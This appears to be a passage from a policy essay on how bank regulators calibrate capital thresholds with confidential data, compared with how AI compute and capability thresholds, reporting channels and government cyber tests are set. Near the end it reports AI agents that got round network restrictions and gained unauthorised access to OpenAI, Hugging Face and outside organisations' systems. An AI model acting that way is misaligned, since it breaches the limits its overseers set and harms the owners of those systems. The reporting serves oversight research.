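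The number of banks included in a cell ranges from 4 to 32, so comparing cells can be misleading. Suppose the sheet shows total mortgages of 1,000 from 32 banks and risky mortgages of 200 from 20 banks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a risky share of 20%, but if those 20 banks hold only 600 of the mortgages, their share is 33%, and the share at the other 12 is unknown. The version of the data for statistical programs has columns for the cell, its value and whether the value is a sum or a mean, but none for the number of banks or whether the value includes the agencies' own estimates.

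### What an outsider can reproduce

Outsiders can reproduce the estimate for the standardised approach fairly closely. The agencies based it mainly on regulatory reports for the second quarter of 2025, and they list the lines and weights they used. The special collection supplied one important input, the distribution of mortgages by loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the property's value). Under the proposal, a mortgage has a lower risk weight if this ratio is low.

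For the invented bank, with mortgages of 400 and corporate loans of 400, the result depends on that distribution.

| Average mortgage weight | Mortgage RWA | Corporate RWA at 95% | Total | Change from 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 380 | 500 | –16.7% |
| 35% | 140 | 380 | 520 | –13.3% |
| 40% | 160 | 380 | 540 | –10.0% |

The agencies put the average mortgage risk weight at about 35%, compared with 50% now for most mortgages. They also reported that separate data they already collected gave 34%. An outsider can use the 35% figure to check the agencies' estimate that mortgage risk-weighted assets will fall by $225 billion. If the average risk weight falls by 15 percentage points, that estimate implies about $1.5 trillion of mortgages, which anyone can compare with the banks' reports. But an outsider can't reproduce the estimate for a particular bank, because the agencies used a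 separate average for each bank that took part in the collection and did not publish those averages.

The agencies also published estimates for some alternatives. Replacing the detailed mortgage table with flat weights of 35% and 45% would reduce RWA by 8.4% instead of 8.6%, which suggests that the table has little effect on the total. It has more effect on which mortgages banks prefer to hold. This kind of comparison was missing for the 72.5% output floor.

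Close reading can still reveal mistakes. The agencies refer to a 90% weight for corporate loans when describing their method for reverse repos (loans that a bank makes against securities), although the proposed weight is 95%. The mistake may be only in the text, but an outsider can't tell whether it is also in the calculation.

The estimate for the largest banks is much harder to reproduce. It depends more on the special collection. The agencies also adjusted the data for growth since June 2023 and for differences between the 2023 and 2026 rules, and the published sums leave out the growth adjustments. The wider estimate also uses stress-test results, some of which the Federal Reserve publishes only as totals.

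Even perfectly accurate sums would not be enough, because a bank has to meet whichever of its requirements is highest. In this invented example, two banks are subject to a risk-based requirement and a leverage requirement.

| | Risk-based | Leverage | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Bank B | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct total | | | 190 |
| Total worked out from the sums | 160 | 170 | 170 |

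An outsider with only the sums gets 170, which is 20 too low. The release therefore lets outsiders check whether the agencies' inputs are plausible, but not whether the final estimate for the largest banks is right.

### How much should regulators publish?

The case for publishing more is partly about fairness. A large bank knows its own data, and trade associations can pool their members' figures, as they did for the market risk rules in 2015, but academics and consumer groups can't. In 2023 the banks complained about secrecy because they opposed an increase in capital requirements. People who oppose the cuts proposed in 2026 could make the same complaint, and they have fewer ways to get the data.

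The main argument against publication is that banks gave the data voluntarily. If the Federal Reserve exposed a bank's trading positions or the weak parts of its loan book, competitors would benefit and fewer banks might answer the next survey. Regulators and the public would then have worse evidence. But this argument weakens as the data get older. By March 2026 the figures were almost three years old, so the Federal Reserve could probably have published more detail without much harm.

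It could also publish the computer code behind the estimates, which need not contain any bank's figures, and let independent researchers run it on the confidential data inside the agency. The researchers could look for errors and test rules that the agencies had not considered, without taking any data away.

The Federal Reserve has already moved towards more openness in its stress tests. In September 2026 it voted six to one to seek public comment every year on its models and scenarios (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Publishing a model is risky because a bank that knows exactly how a test works can rearrange its assets to do well in it. Fully explaining an estimate of a rule's total cost is safer, because no single bank's requirement depends on that estimate.

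The capital rules were still proposals at the start of December 2026. In June, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups had welcomed the new version as an improvement but asked for further changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the Basel III and surcharge rules shortly. She gave no date or new estimate of their effect.

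## How AI thresholds are set now, and what governments learn in confidence

American bank regulators at least had to publish their reasoning when they proposed a new number. Lawmakers explained the main thresholds in AI rules much less fully, and apparently set them without confidential data from developers.

The best-known numbers are compute thresholds. A model falls under a rule if its training took more than a given amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. For models that process text, developers commonly use this approximation:

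training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. A compute threshold is simple but crude, like the leverage ratio for banks. It is harder for outsiders to check than the leverage ratio, because many AI developers keep their training compute secret. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to verify them.

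### The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models with these capabilities must report serious incidents and must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to things like public health, safety or security.

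The threshold was based on the most advanced AI models of 2023. The European Commission said that December that it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so placing GPT-4 above the threshold depended on outside estimates. The Basel Committee similarly calibrated Basel II to the total capital required under the old rules. In neither case had anyone shown that the number marked the point where the danger begins.

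A threshold set to cover only the largest models will soon cover many that are far behind them. According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the legal definition of high-impact capabilities changes as AI advances, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is fixed, so it fits the definition less well as models improve. A new model slightly above the threshold may be far less capable than the best models, but its developer has to make that case to the Commission.

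The threshold can also miss models that deserve attention, so the Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Bank supervisors have a similar power to move a G-SIB to a different bucket.

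Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more computation when the model answers questions, which is called inference. None of the compute thresholds in the paper's comparison covers inference.

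The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, but the law gives no formula for doing so. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. Erben and colleagues propose raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

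### The American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest 2023 model in the data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold was therefore about twice the training compute of any model then known. It was aimed at the next generation of models, while the European threshold covered the leading models of the time.

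The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and it applied a threshold of 10²⁶ until the Secretary did so. It also set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It gave no calculation for either figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California nevertheless kept the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier AI. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

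Three months before the law passed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They advised policymakers to work out what a policy is for before choosing a threshold, and to be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, although the legislature would still have to change the law.

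The 10²⁶ figure has thus remained in use after the order that introduced it ended, though no one has published a study of whether it was right. Reusing the number lets developers prepare for one threshold instead of several. But finding the same number in two laws is weak evidence that the number is right if it was copied from one to the other.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers set their own thresholds, based on dangerous capabilities instead of computation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes this approach in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

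Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Neither document gives a calculation for its figures.

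The definition of harm still lets each developer decide how much help is "meaningful". In a hypothetical case, novices complete a laboratory task 10% of the time without a model and 25% with it. One developer might set the threshold at 20% and another at 30%. The same model would then need stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Banks' internal models also produced this kind of disagreement, but the Committee at least supplied a common formula.

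Toh and Jain note that developers can apply their own frameworks quickly but that nobody independently verifies the result. Competition can also affect the limits developers set, because some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer exceed its usual limits if a competitor has already deployed an unsafe system. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, told developers in July 2026 that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

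The United States now has a government capability threshold as well. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber abilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

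The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that level after consulting other officials. Developers help design a voluntary framework and can ask whether a model qualifies, but the order does not let them set the threshold. The government tests the ability it is worried about, which is more direct than counting FLOP, but outsiders can't judge the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but argues that officials should publish the kinds of ability that matter and the standard of evidence. Similarly, the Basel Committee publishes its formulas and templates but not the banks' answers.

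### A forecast of how many models the thresholds will cover

Before setting a compute threshold, a government would want to know how many models the threshold would cover. Kumar and Manning estimated this in April 2025 using only public data. Their forecast is the nearest AI equivalent of an impact study, although it does not estimate what the rules would cost developers.

They used a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, and fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. The method has four steps:

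1. Project the total computation used for AI. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year, while another analyst's forecast implied 3.4-fold growth in AI computation. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produces 4.1.
2. Assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
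4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns, and count how many exceed each threshold.

In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Suppose that in a later year developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training and the largest model uses 2 × 10²⁶ (both figures are invented). If 90% of the compute goes to models between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, and these models average 6 × 10²⁵, there are 15 of them. All 15 exceed the European threshold, and a few exceed the American one. Kumar and Manning repeated this kind of calculation many times with different assumptions to get a range.

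| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

A fixed threshold therefore covers more new models every year, while one that moves with the largest model covers a fairly steady number, which makes it easier to staff for. But a moving threshold could release dangerous models from oversight, because a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one.

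The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate, and Kumar and Manning admit that their weighting is subjective. After four years, 6.3-fold annual growth would give more than five times as much total computation as 4.1-fold growth, and 3.4-fold growth would give less than half as much. The number of models above a threshold would change by less, because the largest models would grow too. The database leaves out many less prominent models, so the median forecast is probably too low.

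Not every model above 10²⁵ FLOP is subject to European law. Some Chinese developers may not offer their models in the EU, and some video or image models may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify an existing model, and they may take on duties of their own.

The forecast is hard to check. If the counts grew at a constant percentage rate from April 2025 to the median forecast, there would be about 65 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 11 above 10²⁶ by December 2026. The closest thing to a current count is Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models were about to pass the European threshold, which fits rapid growth but is too vague to test the forecast. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which could provide a better count for Europe, though even a perfect count would not show how many of the models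 were dangerous.

### Who reports to whom

Governments do receive private information about models after setting the thresholds. The table covers the main channels.

| Channel | Who takes part | What the government gets | May it go abroad? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models that signed the Code | Model reports, safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Yes, to regulators with a suitable confidentiality agreement | Summaries where these help to manage the risk |
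| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for large ones | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The law provides for sharing incident reports with state and federal bodies | Anonymised yearly information on incidents, from 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | Access to models, often before release | Yes, in joint tests that the developer accepts | Selected findings |
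| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Access to covered models before wider release | Unclear | Very little so far |

The European model reports are the most detailed of these documents. When a developer puts a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report describing the model, its risk assessments and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the AI Office mainly gets the developer's general safety framework for models used only inside the company. They also point out that the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

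Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's binding duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025. The AI Office may therefore get information in different forms from different companies, which would make comparison harder.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its legal position is stronger than that of the Basel Committee's secretariat, which depends on what national supervisors pass on. Its main constraint may be staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned resources inadequate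 and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California gets much less detail. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper note that the office does not receive the underlying test results and cannot independently verify the summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar reporting duties, but it requires developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours.

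From January 2027, the Californian office must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The report need not cover the risk summaries, which would be more useful for choosing a threshold. Anonymity will also be hard to protect with so few companies above 10²⁶ FLOP. If California adopted the Federal Reserve's minimum of four contributors to each figure, it could not publish the number of cyber incidents when only three developers had reported any. Even without a name, a description of an unusual incident might identify the company.

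### Testing by agreement

Testing lets a government look for itself rather than depend on what a developer reports, much as a bank supervisor can inspect the loan files instead of relying on the completed template.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. Confidential access to a model can therefore extend to another country's government if the developer agrees.

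The June 2026 order gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in American AI testing. Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, and it rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

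Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Later in August, an NSA official declined to name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. For banks, readers know at least the template, the number of participants and the average result, but they know none of these for the AI framework.

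Some also question how voluntary the programme is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only.

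The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, and it doesn't prove that the controls were meant as a warning to other companies. But a developer that had watched these events would have good reason to grant the government access if asked. As with banks and their supervisors, such pressure may lead more companies to participate, but a reluctant company can still give only the minimum.

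### Joint tests and international panels

Ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, launched an international network of government AI institutes in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

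When institutes test the same model, differences between their results must come from their methods, as in the Basel Committee's tests with identical portfolios. The exercises are valuable preparation for any common threshold, because a pass mark of 50% means little if the same model scores 40% in one institute's set-up and 60% in another's. But the first exercise used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so it did not require a developer to disclose confidential data.

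The network may gain capacity, since Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. Each new institute would still need an agreement with the developer or help from another government to get access.

International scientific panels have even less access. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is meant to assess existing research and cannot demand data from developers. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, also reviews existing research. Its second edition appeared in February 2026.

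Both panels can gather evidence that governments have overlooked and explain where experts disagree. But they can't do what the Basel Committee did in 2010, when it calculated each bank's shortfall from confidential figures. A developer may have unpublished test results showing that a threshold is in the wrong place, but the panels will learn of them only if the developer or a government chooses to share them.

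### Does anyone pool the data to set a number?

No international body appears to collect comparable confidential data from several AI developers to set a threshold. The AI Office comes close in one respect, because several developers send it model reports. But the companies choose many of their own tests and risk levels, so the reports resemble banks' internal models more than completed impact-study templates. The Commission and the EU's legislators also set the 10²⁵ threshold before any model reports existed.

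The Code of Practice lets developers pool information in a limited way. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far, and they may use aggregate forecasts prepared with other developers. Such forecasts could help the AI Office plan its work, but they would not show whether the risk levels were set correctly.

Developers share some information among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are meant to help companies respond to dangers, and outsiders don't see them. Letting such a group set a binding threshold alone would be risky, since its members would be choosing their own rules.

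A common test could make results easier to compare. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data exclusive helps stop developers from training models on the answers. But setting a threshold would also require deciding which grade is too dangerous.

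The NSA's classified process is the closest known arrangement to a confidential study used to set a number. It may apply the same benchmarks to models from several developers, and the NSA's Director must choose a threshold. But it covers only cyber abilities, and nobody outside the process can tell how many models the NSA has tested or how it uses the results.

Other governments would struggle to adopt a threshold that depends on secret American tests. They may also find it harder to run their own tests. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models even when their developers are willing to provide it.

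## Collecting comparable data from AI developers

An AI impact study would begin like a bank study. Each developer would answer the same questions about its models and send the answers to a body in its own country, which would check them and pass them to a small international secretariat. Nobody seems to have published a full plan for this, but several authors have proposed parts of one.

### Proposals modelled on bank regulation

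The most detailed proposal comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. A bank needs more capital if its assets are riskier, and under Mehta's plan a developer would need stronger safeguards, or "buffers", if its model is riskier. The plan covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and less regulated. Mehta would measure risk in three ways:

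- Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals. It is the training compute multiplied by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, meaning the share of users and other systems the model can affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) is the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access to the model.
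- The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when prompts are hostile or conditions are unfamiliar.

Mehta describes a hypothetical model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with an autonomy score of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has only partly disclosed what the model can access, so the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The regulator uses these higher scores and gets an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. The developer would have avoided that tier if it had disclosed more and confirmed the lower scores.

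The same model falls short on testing. The table shows how Mehta discounts the hours.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum is 1,000 hours, and the model's ARS of 0.62 is also below a minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the model's access to other software, stop adding users and arrange an independent evaluation.

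The weights are placeholders, and some of them would have odd effects. The developer could offset the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, although outsiders would then know no more about the model. ECAR also depends on other companies' models, just as a G-SIB's score depends on other banks. If a competitor released a more autonomous model and this model's autonomy score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 as a result, this model's ECAR would fall by 29%, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

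Under Mehta's proposal, developers' staff, contractors and independent researchers would send findings to a government coordinator, which would rank them by severity and pass them to specialists in cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the technical work. Other countries would have their own coordinators and use the same reporting form. The system would start as a voluntary pilot because neither the bureau nor CAISI has the power to demand such reports.

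Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks is imperfect. No accounting rule makes a developer's figures add up, and no market constantly reprices the risk it poses. AI can change substantially within weeks, and no central bank can step in after a disaster. The metrics could therefore give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous. Mehta proposes treating the metrics as measurements that a pilot would test and correct. This is a good argument for an impact study, since regulators would need the inputs from several developers before they could sensibly choose any of the minimums.

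Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, citing bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can stop the bank from doing something. The paper points to the Basel Committee as a body that sets standards while supervision stays national. Its first, more modest request is that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent experts took to check it.

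*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI standards body, citing precedents in aviation, nuclear energy and anti-money-laundering regulation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that national institutes could contribute to such standards because they can bring developers and public-interest groups together.

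### A one-page template

The draft below is invented, but it borrows from these proposals and from existing practice. The row on research work adapts a measure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Item | What the developer reports | What the template must define | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP used for the model | Whether to include earlier models it builds on | Existing laws and Mehta's ECAR |
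| Common test | Success rate, number of runs, and the computation and tools allowed | The tasks and the limits on effort | Existing government tests |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on during the test, and which apply to staff and customers | A standard list of safeguards | Mehta's reporting form, with a new list |
| Serious incidents | Number by type, and how many records the developer searched | "Serious", and the period covered | Mehta's categories; the search count is new |
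| Research work | Share that AI did unaided | "Task", "unaided" and "success" | OpenAI's measure, with new definitions |

Even training compute needs a definition. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. It could report 5 × 10²⁵ or 2.5 × 10²⁶, depending on whether it counts the earlier training. The American threshold lies between the two figures.

Regulators can compare companies' safeguards more easily from lists of those safeguards than from each company's own names for risk levels. OpenAI, for example, defines its "Critical" cyber level partly by whether a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Another company could use the same word for something else.

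The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If Anthropic hadn't searched, it could honestly have reported none. Developers would also need to correct earlier answers, as banks do, because OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July.

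### Defining AI's share of research

A regulator might want to know how much AI research AI does itself, because automated research could make development too fast for anyone to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% without human help in October, compared with 23% in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

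The 46% is a success rate, not AI's share of research. In this invented example, the company with the lower success rate has handed more of its research to AI.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks given to agents | 600 | 200 |
| Completed unaided | 276 | 160 |
| Success rate | 46% | 80% |
| Share of all tasks | 28% | 16% |

Developer B may have given its agents easier work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a company gave the same agents only these two kinds of task, they would succeed in 68% of them overall if four-fifths were monitoring tasks, and 36% if one-fifth were.

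Companies must also agree on how to count tasks when nobody can tell whether the agent succeeded. The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI's September report excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts. Suppose agents succeed at 37 tasks and fail at 43, and the outcomes of another 20 are uncertain. The success rate is 46% if the company ignores the uncertain outcomes, 37% if it counts them as failures and 57% if it counts them as successes.

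How a company defines "unaided" makes an even larger difference. Fortune (2026) reported from the same September document that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A company that allowed one correction might therefore report double the figure of one that allowed none. Fortune also described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, while the November bands refer to human time. Agents may need only minutes for work that takes a person hours, so the template has to specify whether it uses agent time or human time.

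Estimates of human time could differ between companies too. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses an automated system to analyse how people use OpenAI's coding agent, and measures the size of a task by the hours an experienced person would need. If another company's system overestimated those hours, easy tasks would fall into the longer bands and the company's agents would look better at long tasks.

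Each company could take a random sample of all the research tasks that staff or agents attempted in a given month, weight each by the hours an experienced person would need without AI, and report the weighted share that agents completed with no human input between the first instruction and the final check. Uncertain outcomes would count as failures, and the company would also report how common they were. To check the estimates, every company could estimate the hours for the same 200 task descriptions. If one company's total was 600 hours and another's was 900, the secretariat would know that their figures weren't yet comparable.

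Even with good definitions, the data would measure only part of what matters. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Those decisions may take few hours but have a large effect on the pace of research.

### Government tests as identical portfolios

A common test avoids some of these problems because a government can run it the same way on every model. When the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios, differences in their answers came from the banks' methods. If a government gives AI models identical tasks and equal resources, differences in their scores should reflect the models' abilities. The government can also compare its score for a model with the developer's own score on the same tasks to reveal differences in method.

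The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs such tests. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models try to break into them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that on AISI's hardest range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three are OpenAI models, but AISI said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other companies' models in the future.

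AISI had already compared companies' models on an easier range with 32 steps. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached a similar level to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This test is the closest existing equivalent to the Committee's identical portfolios, although AISI used it to measure ability, not to choose a threshold.

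Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a regulator with a pass mark of 50% couldn't tell whether the true rate was above or below it. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 78%.

The result also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the easier range, but some of its other estimates use a limit of 2.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of models and how fast AI seems to be improving. The template should therefore require results at several fixed limits. Otherwise, a company could make its model look safer by stopping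 the test early.

Test conditions also matter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the hardest range had no security staff watching, that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If every model gets the same head start, a regulator can still rank them. But a threshold depends on the level of ability, which the error makes look higher than it is.

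How much a new model appears to improve depends on the tasks used to test it. On the hardest AISI range, the success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Another evaluator, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol scored 17% and Astra 39% on its hard challenges, and that neither solved any in its top category. A single test that every new model passes is little help in deciding where to put a threshold. A common test would need tasks of many difficulties, and governments would have to add harder ones while keeping some old ones so that results could be compared over time.

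### Checking answers without audited accounts

A bank supervisor can check a completed template against audited accounts and loan files, but no comparable accounts exist for an AI model's abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' private information and verify their safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

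An early AI study would therefore rely partly on trust, but some answers would be easier to check than others. An auditor could compare reported training compute with computing bills, and a government could rerun the common test. The share of research work would be the hardest to verify, because the evidence is the company's internal records and many judgements about them.

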